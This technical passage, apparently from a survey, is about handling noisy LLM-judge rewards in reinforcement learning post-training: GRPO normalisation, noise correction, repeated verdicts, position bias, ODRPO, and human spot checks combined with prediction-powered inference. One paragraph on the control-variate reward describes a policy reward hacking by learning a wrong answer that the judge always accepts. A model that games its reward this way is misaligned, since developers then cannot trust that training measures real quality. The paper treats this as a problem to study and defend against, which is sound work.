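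In the running example, the judge accepts each good output with probability 0.8, so there is nothing to learn from comparing eight good outputs to the same prompt. But the judge gives all eight the same verdict only 17% of the time. If it accepts six and rejects two, GRPO assigns +0.58 to each accepted output and −1.73 to each rejected one, and the policy gets a full-sized update in a random direction. These updates are noise rather than bias because they would cancel over many repetitions, but a training run uses each group only once.

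For 0-or-1 verdicts, Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average direction terms of the accepted and rejected outputs. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, that factor would be squared. The standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it always enlarges the update, most of all when the verdicts are lopsided. For example, if a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, there is about a 28% chance that it accepts exactly one. The division then triples the push towards that answer.

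Finer-grained scores can make the problem worse. If a judge gives eight equally good essays scores between 7.0 and 7.1, the division makes those differences as large as if the scores had ranged from 2 to 9. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the resulting error in the update for a prompt is at least proportional to the noise variance divided by the variance of that prompt's rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved training when the rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact 0-or-1 rewards.

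The division has some merit when rewards are clean, because it gives more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, stalled on them. With a noisy judge, however, many of the rare acceptances on hard prompts are mistakes, so Dr. GRPO seems the better default. DAPO, another variant, discards groups in which all verdicts agree. It would discard only 17% of the groups of eight good outputs described above, because noise makes the verdicts disagree in the rest.

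### What noise-corrected GRPO corrects

Correcting verdicts for known error rates doesn't change GRPO's update if those rates are the same for every output. The correction subtracts the false-positive rate from each verdict and divides the result by J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. Subtracting the group mean cancels the first step. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the second, because the correction has also divided the standard deviation by J.

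*Noise-corrected GRPO* gets an effect from the correction in two other ways. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction multiplies the reward part of its update by 1/J. A higher learning rate would also scale up the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but the correction leaves that penalty unchanged. Applying the correction is therefore equivalent to multiplying the penalty's weight by J and taking larger steps. With error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, J is 0.3, so the weight of 0.01 used in the experiments becomes an effective 0.003.

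The penalty may also explain why two theoretical results conflict. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that random flips lower the accuracy at which training settles, whereas Rad and colleagues concluded that flips only slow training. Their equation for the policy's share of bad outputs has no such penalty. When there is a penalty, it balances a weaker reward signal sooner, so training would settle at a lower accuracy.

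For GRPO itself, the method changes the divisor to an estimate of the standard deviation of true correctness. It computes this by subtracting the variance that random flips would produce from the variance of the corrected verdicts, then taking the square root. The estimate can be badly off in small groups. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.2, the false-negative rate is 0.1, and the judge accepts one output out of five. The judge would accept one in five on average even if every output were wrong, so the corrected verdicts average zero. But the new divisor is less than half the old one, so the push towards the accepted output more than doubles.

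The analysis assumes that flips depend only on the prompt and on whether the answer is correct, and that the judge is better than chance. For real reward models, the team estimated its single pair of error rates on 20% of the dataset, after deliberately corrupting half of the correct answers. The false-positive rate therefore describes artificial mistakes and may not match the rate for the policy's own mistakes. The table shows some of the results for Dr. GRPO as percentages of test problems solved. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, and APPS contains programming tasks.

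| Model and task | Source of errors | False-positive, false-negative rate | Uncorrected | Corrected | Clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Random flips | 0.3, 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Random flips | 0.1, 0.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | Random flips | 0.3, 0.4 | 24.9 | 31.6 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Reward model | 0.02, 0.39 | 52.5 | 59.2 | – |
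| Qwen3-0.6B, APPS | Reward model | 0.53, 0.23 | 9.0 | 10.5 | – |

The gains are consistent in direction, but the experiments used a single random seed, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the correction. In the second row, the corrected run beat the run with clean rewards by five points, although the two have the same average update. The team suggests that the correction also acts as regularisation, but the difference could be due to chance. The results for GRPO raise the same doubt. With one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% for raw verdicts, 72.8% for corrected verdicts with the ordinary divisor, and 79.1% with the new divisor. The first two should be the same algorithm, yet they differ by more than the 2.6 points that the full method gained. None of the comparisons varied the weight of the penalty, which would be simpler to try first.

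### Scoring a group under the same conditions

Common random numbers is an old technique from Monte Carlo simulation. To compare two queue designs, for example, one runs both on the same simulated customers, so that a busy day affects both equally. *Cord* (2026) gives a short proof of the benefit in a reinforcement learning setting. Each reward is the sum of a part m(u), which depends on the conditions u, and a remainder. If two outputs face the same conditions, m(u) cancels in the difference between their rewards. If each draws its own conditions, the variance of the difference is larger by 2 · Var(m(u)).

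All outputs in a group should be scored with the same judge, rubric and instruction wording. Otherwise, an output can win because a more lenient judge scored it. In Sunkavalli's essay-scoring data, using one judge for both essays in a comparison would remove the differences in severity, which made up about 43% of the judge-related variance, without any extra scoring. Switching judges can change scores much more than rerunning the same judge. On a benchmark for the German public sector, *MÖVE* (2026) found that scores for the same output had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.22 across three judges, but only 0.04 to 0.05 across ten runs of one judge.

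If one judge scores the whole run, its preferences become a persistent error. A developer with several judges can instead switch judges between prompts and have the same judge score every output in a group. The judge's severity then cancels within each group, and individual preferences average out over the run, although training now targets the panel's average opinion.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, provide some evidence from training that shared errors do less harm than independent ones. They trained models to write short Python programs and corrupted 10% of the test results in several ways. When they inverted the results for a whole group at once, Qwen3 8B finished with a score of 0.883, against 0.884 with clean rewards. When they inverted each output's results independently, it finished at 0.863. The gap was larger for GLM4 9B, which finished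 at 0.895 with group errors and 0.835 with independent ones.

The average reward for each output is the same whether errors invert whole groups or hit outputs independently at the same rate. But inverting 10% of groups reverses every advantage in those groups and leaves the rest intact, while independent errors would put at least one wrong reward in 57% of groups of eight. Some settings had only one or two runs, with 90 validation problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The noise was also redrawn each time a prompt came up.

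Sharing conditions helps only if those conditions affect the outputs in a similar way. A rubric that favours long answers raises some scores in a group more than others, so the error doesn't cancel. Varying the rubric's wording from one prompt to the next would at least turn part of that error into noise that differs between prompts. Sharing conditions also helps when measuring progress, so the developer should test two checkpoints on the same questions. In one example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing the questions while also reducing the noise in each model's answers cut the overall noise at least threefold.

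### Comparing two outputs directly

A judge can also read two outputs side by side and pick the better one. As Christiano argued, this may avoid uncertainty that would affect each score if the outputs were scored separately. For instance, if the judge is unsure how much detail a prompt calls for, it has to decide only once for both outputs.

Whether the comparison is less noisy depends on how often the outputs really differ in quality. In the running example, the difference between two separate verdicts on outputs to the same prompt has a noise variance of 0.32, twice that of a single verdict. This difference averages 0.6 when one output is good and the other poor. Suppose a developer instead makes the judge pick the better output, scores the choice as +0.6 or −0.6, and the judge is always right when the outputs differ. Those pairs then have no noise. But in about five pairs in six, both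 outputs are good or both are poor, so the judge has to guess, which produces a variance of 0.36. The average over all pairs is 0.30, barely below 0.32, though the comparison takes one judge call instead of two. Letting the judge declare a tie would remove most of this noise if it can recognise ties.

Comparing outputs also introduces an error that scoring them separately avoids, because judges often favour an output for its position. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 samples and chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on only 142, choosing the second summary on 68 and the first on 38. Position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*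 (2026), and samples from a single policy usually will be.

Choosing the order at random makes the position effect average to zero, but judging each pair in both orders cancels it within the pair. Suppose a judge prefers output A 90% of the time when A comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second, for an average of 60%. The mean of two calls in random order has a variance of 0.12, while the mean of one call in each order has a variance of 0.075. The reduction can be larger when the two outputs are equally good. If the judge always chooses by position when it sees no difference, each output wins once and the pair adds no noise.

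Removing position bias does not guarantee a better judge. Position bias can also affect rubric scoring, where a judge may favour a score because of its place in the list of options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared ten judgments with balanced orderings of the options to ten judgments in one fixed order. Balancing detectably improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and all 8 involved judges with a strong position bias. The results for the other four were inconclusive.

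## Dividing a budget between repeated verdicts and new outputs

A baseline cannot remove verdict noise, so the developer has to average it out, either by asking the judge again about the same output or by generating another output for the judge to score. New outputs average out every source of variance, but each requires a generation as well as a judge call. A repeated verdict needs no new generation, but it reduces only the verdict noise.

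### The best number of verdicts per output

The average of k independent verdicts on one output has a noise variance of (verdict noise)/k. The outputs themselves also differ, and this between-output variance does not depend on k. Averaging over n independent outputs divides the total by n:

variance = (between-output variance + verdict noise / k) / n

Each output costs one generation plus k judge calls, so a fixed budget pays for n = budget / (output cost + k × judge cost) outputs. Substituting this for n shows that the developer should minimise the variance per output times the cost per output. Multiplied out, that product has two terms that depend on k. One is between-output variance × judge cost × k, which grows with k, and the other is verdict noise × output cost / k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal:

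best k = √[ (output cost × verdict noise) / (judge cost × between-output variance) ]

In the running example, the verdict noise is 0.16 and a judge call uses a fifth as much of the budget as an output. If the algorithm subtracts only the overall acceptance rate, differences between prompts and between outputs both contribute to the between-output variance, which is 0.09, and the best k is about 3. A perfect prompt baseline reduces that variance to 0.03 and raises the best k to about 5. A better baseline raises the best k because more of the remaining variance comes from the judge.

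| Verdicts per output | Cost per output | Variance per output, with prompt baseline | Cost × variance, with prompt baseline | Cost × variance, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.190 | 0.228 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.110 | 0.154 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.229 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.062 | 0.124 | 0.244 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.286 |
| 16 | 4.2 | 0.040 | 0.168 | 0.420 |

With the prompt baseline, going from one verdict per output to five cuts the variance by 46% on the same budget, even though the budget then covers only 600 outputs instead of 1,000. Using anywhere from three to eight verdicts keeps the variance within about 8% of the minimum, so rough estimates of the noise and the costs are good enough.

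The best k depends heavily on the price of a verdict. If a judge call cost as much as an output, it would fall to about 2. For a human label that costs a hundred times as much as an output, the formula gives 0.2 labels per output, so the developer should label only some outputs.

### When the formula carries over to policy gradients

The formula is for a plain average, but a policy gradient averages the advantage times the direction term ∇ log π. The result still holds if the squared length of the direction term is unrelated to both the verdict noise and the squared advantage. If long answers have both longer direction terms and noisier verdicts, the developer should weight both variances by the squared length of the direction term, which will usually raise the best k.

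The verdicts must also be independent given the output, and the reward must enter the update linearly. GRPO breaks the linearity condition by dividing by the standard deviation. A leave-one-out baseline doesn't change the best k, because with groups of G outputs it multiplies both parts of the variance by G/(G − 1). The cost of an output should include the training update as well as the generation.

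Each new output also gives the policy another chance to find a rare good answer, a benefit that variance doesn't measure. On hard prompts, this probably justifies more outputs and fewer verdicts per output than the formula recommends.

### How often the advantage has the right sign

Another way to see the effect of repeated verdicts is to ask how often the update pushes an output in the right direction. Zheng and colleagues derive this probability for an algorithm that subtracts the group mean. If the errors in the scores are independent and Gaussian with variance σ², subtracting the mean of G scores leaves an error of variance σ²(1 − 1/G), because each output's own error is also part of the mean. For an output whose true reward is one standard deviation from its group's mean, the probability is

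P(correct sign) = Φ( √SNR / √(1 − 1/G) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the true rewards within the group divided by σ².

In the running example, one verdict per output gives an SNR of 0.03/0.16, or about 0.19, and five verdicts raise it to 0.94. With groups of eight, the advantage of an output one standard deviation from the mean has the right sign about 68% of the time with one verdict and 85% with five. For an output half a standard deviation from the mean, the probabilities are 59% and 70%. The one-verdict probabilities are rough because single 0-or-1 verdicts are far from Gaussian.

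Larger groups do not improve these odds, since G affects them only through the small correction for an output's own error. They help by averaging over more outputs, each still as likely to have the wrong sign. Sign accuracy is therefore a poor target. Sixteen verdicts per output would raise it to about 97%, but for the same budget the gradient estimate would have a third more variance than with five.

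### The floor set by correlated errors

So far the verdicts on an output have had independent errors. If any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

error variance × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

As k grows, the error variance of the average verdict approaches ρ times that of a single verdict. With a correlation of 0.2, unlimited verdicts reduce the variance only as much as five independent ones. The correlation usually comes from persistent errors. In Sunkavalli's data, the persistent disagreement about particular essays corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65, so unlimited repeats from one of those judges would reduce the variance as much as about one and a half independent scores.

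The shared part of the error acts like extra variance between outputs, so it also lowers the best k. If a fifth of the 0.16 in the running example were shared among verdicts, the best k with a prompt baseline would be about 3 instead of 5. New outputs average out shared errors that vary randomly from one output to the next, but not errors that consistently favour a feature the policy can learn to produce.

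Using several different judges lowers the correlation only to the extent that their mistakes differ. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which tests model judges on debate speeches, combined three relatively weak judges, GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and gained about five points. Combining the stronger judges had no effect, possibly because they made much the same mistakes, which averaging could do little to reduce.

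### Majority votes and means

The mean of k verdicts has the same expected value as a single verdict, but a majority vote does not. If a judge accepts an output 60% of the time, a majority vote over nine verdicts accepts it 73% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as the number of verdicts grows. The vote is another nonlinear function of the reward, so it changes the training target from the judge's acceptance probability to whether that probability exceeds one half.

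A majority vote can help when the real target is correctness. In the running example, nine votes would accept a good output 98% of the time and a poor one 2% of the time, compared with 80% and 20% for a single verdict. But if the judge accepts a wrong answer 60% of the time, voting will accept that answer even more often. Voting also hides differences between outputs whose acceptance probabilities are on the same side of one half. Outputs with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.95 end up less than 0.02 apart after nine votes, so the policy earns little extra reward for producing the better one.

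A developer who trusts the judge's probabilities should therefore use the mean. A majority vote makes sense if the judge is right more often than wrong on nearly every output, but checking this requires trusted labels.

### An ordinal alternative to more verdicts

In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) tried to make training less sensitive to noisy scores without collecting more of them. They first measured the noise by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied instructions, and having Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct score every response 16 times from 1 to 10.

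For each prompt, they computed Kendall's W, which measures how well several rankings of the same items agree. W is 1 if all 16 rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The median W was 0.614, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two scoring runs, and some prompts had much lower values. They conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9. For some responses, the standard deviation of the scores reached about 4.5 points.

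Part of this may come from the scoring instructions, under which a response gets the lowest score if it violates any of five requirements. A judge that is unsure about a violation will sometimes give a very low score and sometimes a high one. The judge also had to give its score before any reasoning. W is also low whenever the eight responses are about equally good, however careful the judge is, so 0.614 reflects both the judge and this set of responses.

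ODRPO replaces each score with a series of yes-or-no questions, from whether it is at least 2 to whether it is at least 10. For each threshold t, the algorithm sets an indicator to 1 if the score reaches t, subtracts the share of the group that reached t, and divides by the indicator's standard deviation. It then adds up the results. Without the division, the sum would equal the score minus the group mean, so the whole effect comes from normalising each threshold separately.

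For example, a group might have four scores of 6, three of 7, and a mistaken 1 for a response that deserved a 6. Under GRPO, the mistaken 1 inflates the group's standard deviation, which shrinks the difference in advantage between a 7 and a 6 from 2.07 to 0.54. Under ODRPO, only the threshold at 7 separates those two scores. The mistaken 1 fails that threshold just as a 6 would, so the difference stays at 2.07 before a final rescaling over the whole batch.

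The mistaken response itself does not get this protection. It fails five thresholds that all the others pass, and the division enlarges each failure because only one response in eight failed. Under GRPO, its negative advantage is 3.8 times as large as the positive advantage of a response scored 7, and under ODRPO with equal weights it is 4.4 times as large.

Patel and colleagues therefore weight the thresholds. Their Gini weights give more weight to thresholds that about half the group reaches, with some extra for higher ones, and reduce the ratio to 2.9. The Gini-Median version also gives less weight to thresholds below the group's median score, which reduces the ratio to 2.2.

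The ODRPO experiments trained two models with eight outputs per prompt and one score per output. The table shows results before and after adding ODRPO with Gini-Median weights. MaxRL is similar to GRPO but divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. FACTS Grounding tests whether answers stick to a given document, AlpacaEval measures the win rate against the untrained model, and IFEval tests instruction following.

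| Model and method | FACTS Grounding | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 19.0 → 20.0 | 56.9 → 58.1 | 64.8 → 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 14.2 → 16.3 | 53.2 → 57.2 | 66.1 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 12.2 → 13.0 | 55.3 → 56.4 | 65.2 → 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 11.7 → 13.3 | 55.3 → 56.0 | 64.3 → 66.4 |

ODRPO does better in ten of the twelve comparisons, but most of the gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate has a standard error of nearly two points, and only one of the four gains there is clearly larger than that. For Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, equal weights did almost as well on average as Gini-Median weights (47.8 against 48.1), so it is hard to attribute the gains to the weighting. The reward of the ordinary GRPO run crashed about 60% of the way through training, while the ODRPO runs stayed stable.

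The comparison with repeated scoring used Qwen2.5-7B and MaxRL. Each output was scored 1, 8, 16 or 32 times, and the most common score was the reward. Ordinary MaxRL reached 53.2 on AlpacaEval with one score per output and at best 54.6, with 16 scores. ODRPO reached 56.9 or 57.2 with one score, depending on the weights, with no measurable increase in time per step. Its Gini-Median version reached 59.8 with 32 scores, so repeated scoring still helped under ODRPO.

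It is too early to conclude that a better algorithm makes extra verdicts unnecessary. Using the most common of 16 scores discards much of their information and, like a majority vote, changes the target. Averaging the scores would have been the more natural comparison and might have helped ordinary MaxRL more. Every run also used eight outputs per prompt, so the experiment does not show whether the money for extra verdicts would have been better spent on new outputs.

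ODRPO also has a theoretical motivation. With three or more reward levels, the average GRPO update is generally not the gradient of any single objective, so training doesn't consistently increase any fixed quantity. Patel and colleagues prove this with a small counterexample and show that the ordinal version does have an objective. For large groups, it is a sum of terms proportional to arcsin √P, where P is the probability of reaching each threshold. Even with perfect scores, ODRPO would therefore optimize something slightly different from the average score. Patel and colleagues also note that the Gini-Median weights and the batch rescaling break the guarantee that an objective exists.

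### Averaging scores on RewardBench 2

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested the mean directly, though without training a policy. It used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which a judge must pick the best of four responses. The judge scored each response from 1 to 10, and an example counted as correct only if the best response had the highest mean score, with no tie.

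With GPT-5.4 as the judge, averaging eight scores raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. Most of the gain came from the first three scores. Smaller models gained more, with GPT-5.4 mini improving by 14.4 points and GPT-5.4 nano by 19.1. With eight scores, the mini model reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost of one round of scoring by the full model.

Much of this improvement may come from breaking ties. The share of ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, and every tie counted as an error. Breaking ties at random could have raised the single-score accuracy by up to 10 points. In training, a tie between two outputs doesn't push the policy toward either, which does much less harm than pushing it toward the wrong one. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how much averaging would improve a reward.

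The eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the provider charged for the input once. Each additional score therefore cost about 57% as much as the first. In the running example, the same discount would raise the best number of verdicts with a prompt baseline from about 5 to 7.

Lail and Markham also added one sentence to the prompt on what mattered in each category, such as valid reasoning in mathematics. This cost almost nothing and raised the full model's accuracy by 3 points with one score and 2 points with eight. With the added sentence and eight scores, GPT-5.4 mini matched the full model's 81.5% at about a quarter of the cost. The best result overall, 85.8%, also came from a small model. Clearer instructions can correct errors the judge would otherwise repeat on every call, so they are worth trying before paying for repeats.

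### Asking about the most informative criteria

When a judge grades with a rubric, the developer can also choose which criteria to check. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from educational testing. It assumes that each output has a single underlying quality z and satisfies a criterion with probability Φ(a(z − b)). The difficulty b is the quality at which an output has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination a determines how sharply that chance rises around b. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion.

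A criterion gives little information about which output is better if all of them pass it or all of them fail it. In the paper's data, between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for all outputs in a group. The method therefore uses its current estimates of the outputs' quality to predict how informative each unjudged criterion would be. It has the judge apply the most informative one to the whole group, updates the estimates, and repeats until the budget runs out.

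Using half the criteria cut the new method's judge requests by 49% on medical and science tasks. Across four datasets, the trained policy satisfied about as many criteria as one trained with ordinary GRPO on the full rubric, scoring within 0.1 points of GRPO's 73.4%. The new method reached 74.6% with the full rubric, so halving the budget removed nearly all of its advantage over GRPO. Choosing half the criteria at random lowered ordinary GRPO's score by 2.3 points. Each condition had only one training run, so differences of about a point may not be reliable.

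Judging was the longest measured stage of every training step, and halving it shortened the whole step by 24% to 29%. Repeating questions would have been a poor use of that time, because when Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts on the same question, only 1.3% of the verdicts differed from the majority. With so little verdict noise, the allocation formula favours one verdict per question, and the budget is better spent on other criteria or new outputs.

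The saving changes the target, because the inferred quality replaces the points that the rubric's writers assigned. Inferring this quality also requires assuming that all criteria measure the same thing. A rubric that rewards both completeness and brevity violates this assumption, since an output that does better on one may do worse on the other.

### How many outputs to generate per prompt

The developer must also decide how to divide the outputs among prompts. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics with 4, 8, 16 or 32 outputs per prompt. For a given number of prompts, 32 outputs per prompt gave the best results. For a given amount of compute, the best number of outputs per prompt rose with the budget. They attribute this to a trade-off, since more outputs per prompt reduce the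 variance of each update but increase the compute it takes.

Their rewards came from checking the final answer, so there was no verdict noise. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta used rewards that included verdicts from model judges. They also found that performance rose with the number of outputs per prompt and then levelled off. Neither study varied the number of verdicts per output, so its interaction with the number of outputs per prompt remains untested in training.

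The number of outputs can also differ between prompts. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, use an algorithm that chooses which prompt to sample next after each output. Its objective is to make the least varied group in the batch as varied as possible, so it moves on once a prompt has produced both right and wrong answers and samples more from prompts whose answers have been all right or all wrong. With the same total number of outputs, this gave higher accuracy than GRPO in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, with a median gain of 3.5 points. They chose this objective from six candidates by comparing test accuracy, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

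These rewards also came from checking answers. With a noisy judge, the algorithm would often stop sampling a prompt when its rewards differed only because of noise. Using earlier rewards to decide when to stop can also introduce bias. If a developer samples until the first acceptance and the true acceptance rate is 50%, the average share of accepted outputs in a group will be 69%.

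## Combining a few human labels with many cheap judgments

Collecting more judgments from the same judge cannot remove its bias. If the target is what a careful human would say, the developer also needs human labels for at least a small random fraction of the outputs. A control variate combines these labels with the judge's scores. The judge scores every output, which keeps the reward fairly steady, and the human labels correct the judge's bias.

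### Correcting the judge with spot checks

Suppose a human checks each output with probability p. Let S be the judge's score, let Y be the label that the human gives or would have given, and let C be 1 if the human checks the output and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = S + (C/p) · (Y − S)

Every output receives the judge's score. If a human also checks the output, we subtract the judge's score from the human's, divide the difference by p, the fraction of outputs that humans check, and add the result to the judge's score. We divide by p because each check represents 1/p outputs. If humans check 5% of outputs, each difference is multiplied by 20.

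To see that this reward is unbiased, fix the output, its score and its label, and average over the random decision to check it. C averages p, so C/p averages 1, and

E(R | S, Y) = S + (Y − S) = Y

The judge's score cancels, so the result holds however bad the judge is. The developer has to know p, and the decision to check an output can't depend on what the human would say. The judge must also score checked and unchecked outputs in the same way. If it saw the human's label first, for example, its scores would be more accurate on checked outputs than on the rest. Unlike the error-rate correction, this method doesn't assume that the judge's error rates stay the same during training.

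The judge's quality does affect the variance. Writing the reward as Y + (C/p − 1)(Y − S) gives

Var(R) = Var(Y) + (1 − p)/p · E( (Y − S)² )

The first term would remain even if humans checked every output. The second comes from checking only some outputs, and it depends on how far the judge's scores are from the human labels. If humans check 5% of outputs and the labels are split evenly between 0 and 1, Var(Y) is 0.25 and (1 − p)/p is 19.

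| Value used for S | Average of (Y − S)² | Variance per output | Labels needed, compared with checking every output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human labels alone) | 0.50 | 9.75 | 1.95 times as many |
| A constant 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.00 | the same number |
| A judge that agrees with humans 90% of the time | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.43 times as many |

The last column compares the number of human labels needed for an equally precise average. The constant works as a baseline and costs nothing, but the developer has to subtract it from the label before multiplying by 20. Subtracting the mean from rewards that are already 0 or 20 leaves the variance at 9.75.

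With the judge, most of the remaining variance comes from a few outputs. The human and the judge disagree on a tenth of the checked outputs, so about one output in 200 has a reward of 20 or −19, while the others have 0 or 1. A training algorithm that clips extreme rewards would therefore mainly remove the corrections and bring back much of the judge's bias.

These rare corrections also have to counter reward hacking. If the policy finds a wrong answer that the judge always accepts, that answer earns 1 when nobody checks it and −19 when someone does, which averages to the correct reward of 0. But if a batch contains 20 such answers, there is a 36% chance that nobody checks any of them, and the update reinforces all 20. Larger batches or more frequent checks make this less likely.

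### Prediction-powered inference and the tuning weight

The corrected reward, averaged over many outputs, estimates the policy's average performance. This is essentially prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Their estimator adds the average human-minus-judge difference on labelled outputs to the judge's average score on unlabelled ones.

*Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) traces the same idea to older research on missing data and surrogate outcomes. In a medical trial, for instance, an enzyme level in the blood can serve as a cheap surrogate for heart muscle damage. Statisticians call this type of estimator doubly robust, because its average is right if either the checking probabilities or the predictions are right. Here the developer sets the checking probabilities, so the average is right even if the predictions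 are wrong.

According to Ji and colleagues, the best score to use in place of a missing label is the expected human label given what is known about the output. In the example, humans accept 90% of the outputs that the judge accepts and 10% of those it rejects. Replacing the judge's scores of 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the variance from 2.15 to 1.96.

For a 0-or-1 judge, a single tuning weight λ achieves the same thing by shrinking the judge's scores towards the average:

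adjusted score = mean label + λ · (S − mean score), with the best λ = Cov(Y, S) / Var(S)

In the example, the weight λ is 0.8. Setting λ to zero removes the judge's scores from the reward, and a negative λ reverses the scores of a judge that is usually wrong. The reward stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, because the proof holds for any score.

Tuning matters most when the judge is weak. At full weight, a judge that agrees with humans only 70% of the time would raise the variance to 5.95, which is worse than using a constant. At its best weight of 0.4, the variance is 4.24. The developer has to estimate λ from human labels, preferably from earlier batches, because fitting it to the current batch can introduce bias, as it can with baselines.

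### How many labels a judge can save

With the best weight, the average squared difference between the human label and the adjusted score is Var(Y) · (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between judge and human. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

Var(R) = Var(Y)/p · (1 − (1 − p)ρ²)

With a constant instead of a judge, the variance is Var(Y)/p. The judge therefore makes each human label worth 1/(1 − (1 − p)ρ²) labels. As the checked fraction gets smaller, this approaches

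1/(1 − ρ²)

The limit is about 2 for a correlation of 0.7 and about 5 for a correlation of 0.9. The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.8, so its limit is 2.8, and each label is worth 2.55 when 5% of outputs are checked. Scoring more outputs with the same judge cannot push the gain past the limit. Once the gain is near the limit, reducing the variance much further requires more human labels or a better judge.

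Averaging a judge's verdicts can improve it. Suppose a single verdict from the judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.5 with the human label. Averaging five verdicts cuts the variance of the judge's score from 0.25 to about 0.12 without changing its covariance with the labels. The correlation rises to about 0.72, and the limiting value of each human label rises from 1.3 to about 2.1. Since five judge calls cost far less than a human label, averaging is probably worthwhile whenever verdict noise is large.

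In training, what matters is how well the judge's scores correlate with human scores among outputs to the same prompt, because a good baseline already removes differences between prompts. A judge can correlate well with humans over a whole dataset because its scores reflect which prompts are hard, yet be poor at picking the best of eight answers to one prompt. The correlation over the whole dataset would then overstate how many human labels the judge saves.

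### The factor-of-two limit

The savings are smaller when the policy is at least as accurate as its judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. The judge then saves at most half the human labels, however many outputs it scores.

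Suppose a policy's answers and a judge's verdicts are each right 90% of the time. The most useful judge with this accuracy would reject every wrong answer, along with some correct ones. Even then, half its rejections would be mistakes, and each human label would be worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If half the judge's mistakes were instead accepting wrong answers, each label would be worth about 1.25. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

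With the same 90% agreement, the figure was as high as 2.8 when the human labels split evenly. Agreement rates are therefore a poor guide to how many labels a judge will save, so developers should measure the correlation instead.

The theorem assumes that labels and verdicts are both 0 or 1, that humans check a uniformly random sample, and that the estimator is unbiased. For graded judge scores, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference. Applying the limit to judges that are no better than the model also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Where checking is much easier, a weak model can still judge accurately. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε.

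In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the best possible gain with 0-or-1 verdicts stayed below two, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its chosen answers raised the gain somewhat, and with Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, it slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B as well. These models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on the generation of models.

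A training run can reach the limit partway through. Early on, when perhaps half of the policy's answers are right, a 90% accurate judge may save well over half the human labels. Once the policy is right more than 90% of the time, the same judge can save at most half, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

### Measured savings

Recent measurements fit the formula fairly well. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) describes a software library built at the consultancy Emerton Data and tests it on R-Judge, a collection of 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts had marked whether each agent's behaviour created a security risk. The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged about 65.5% of the conversations as risky, while the experts flagged 52.5%. The correlation between their judgments was about 0.59.

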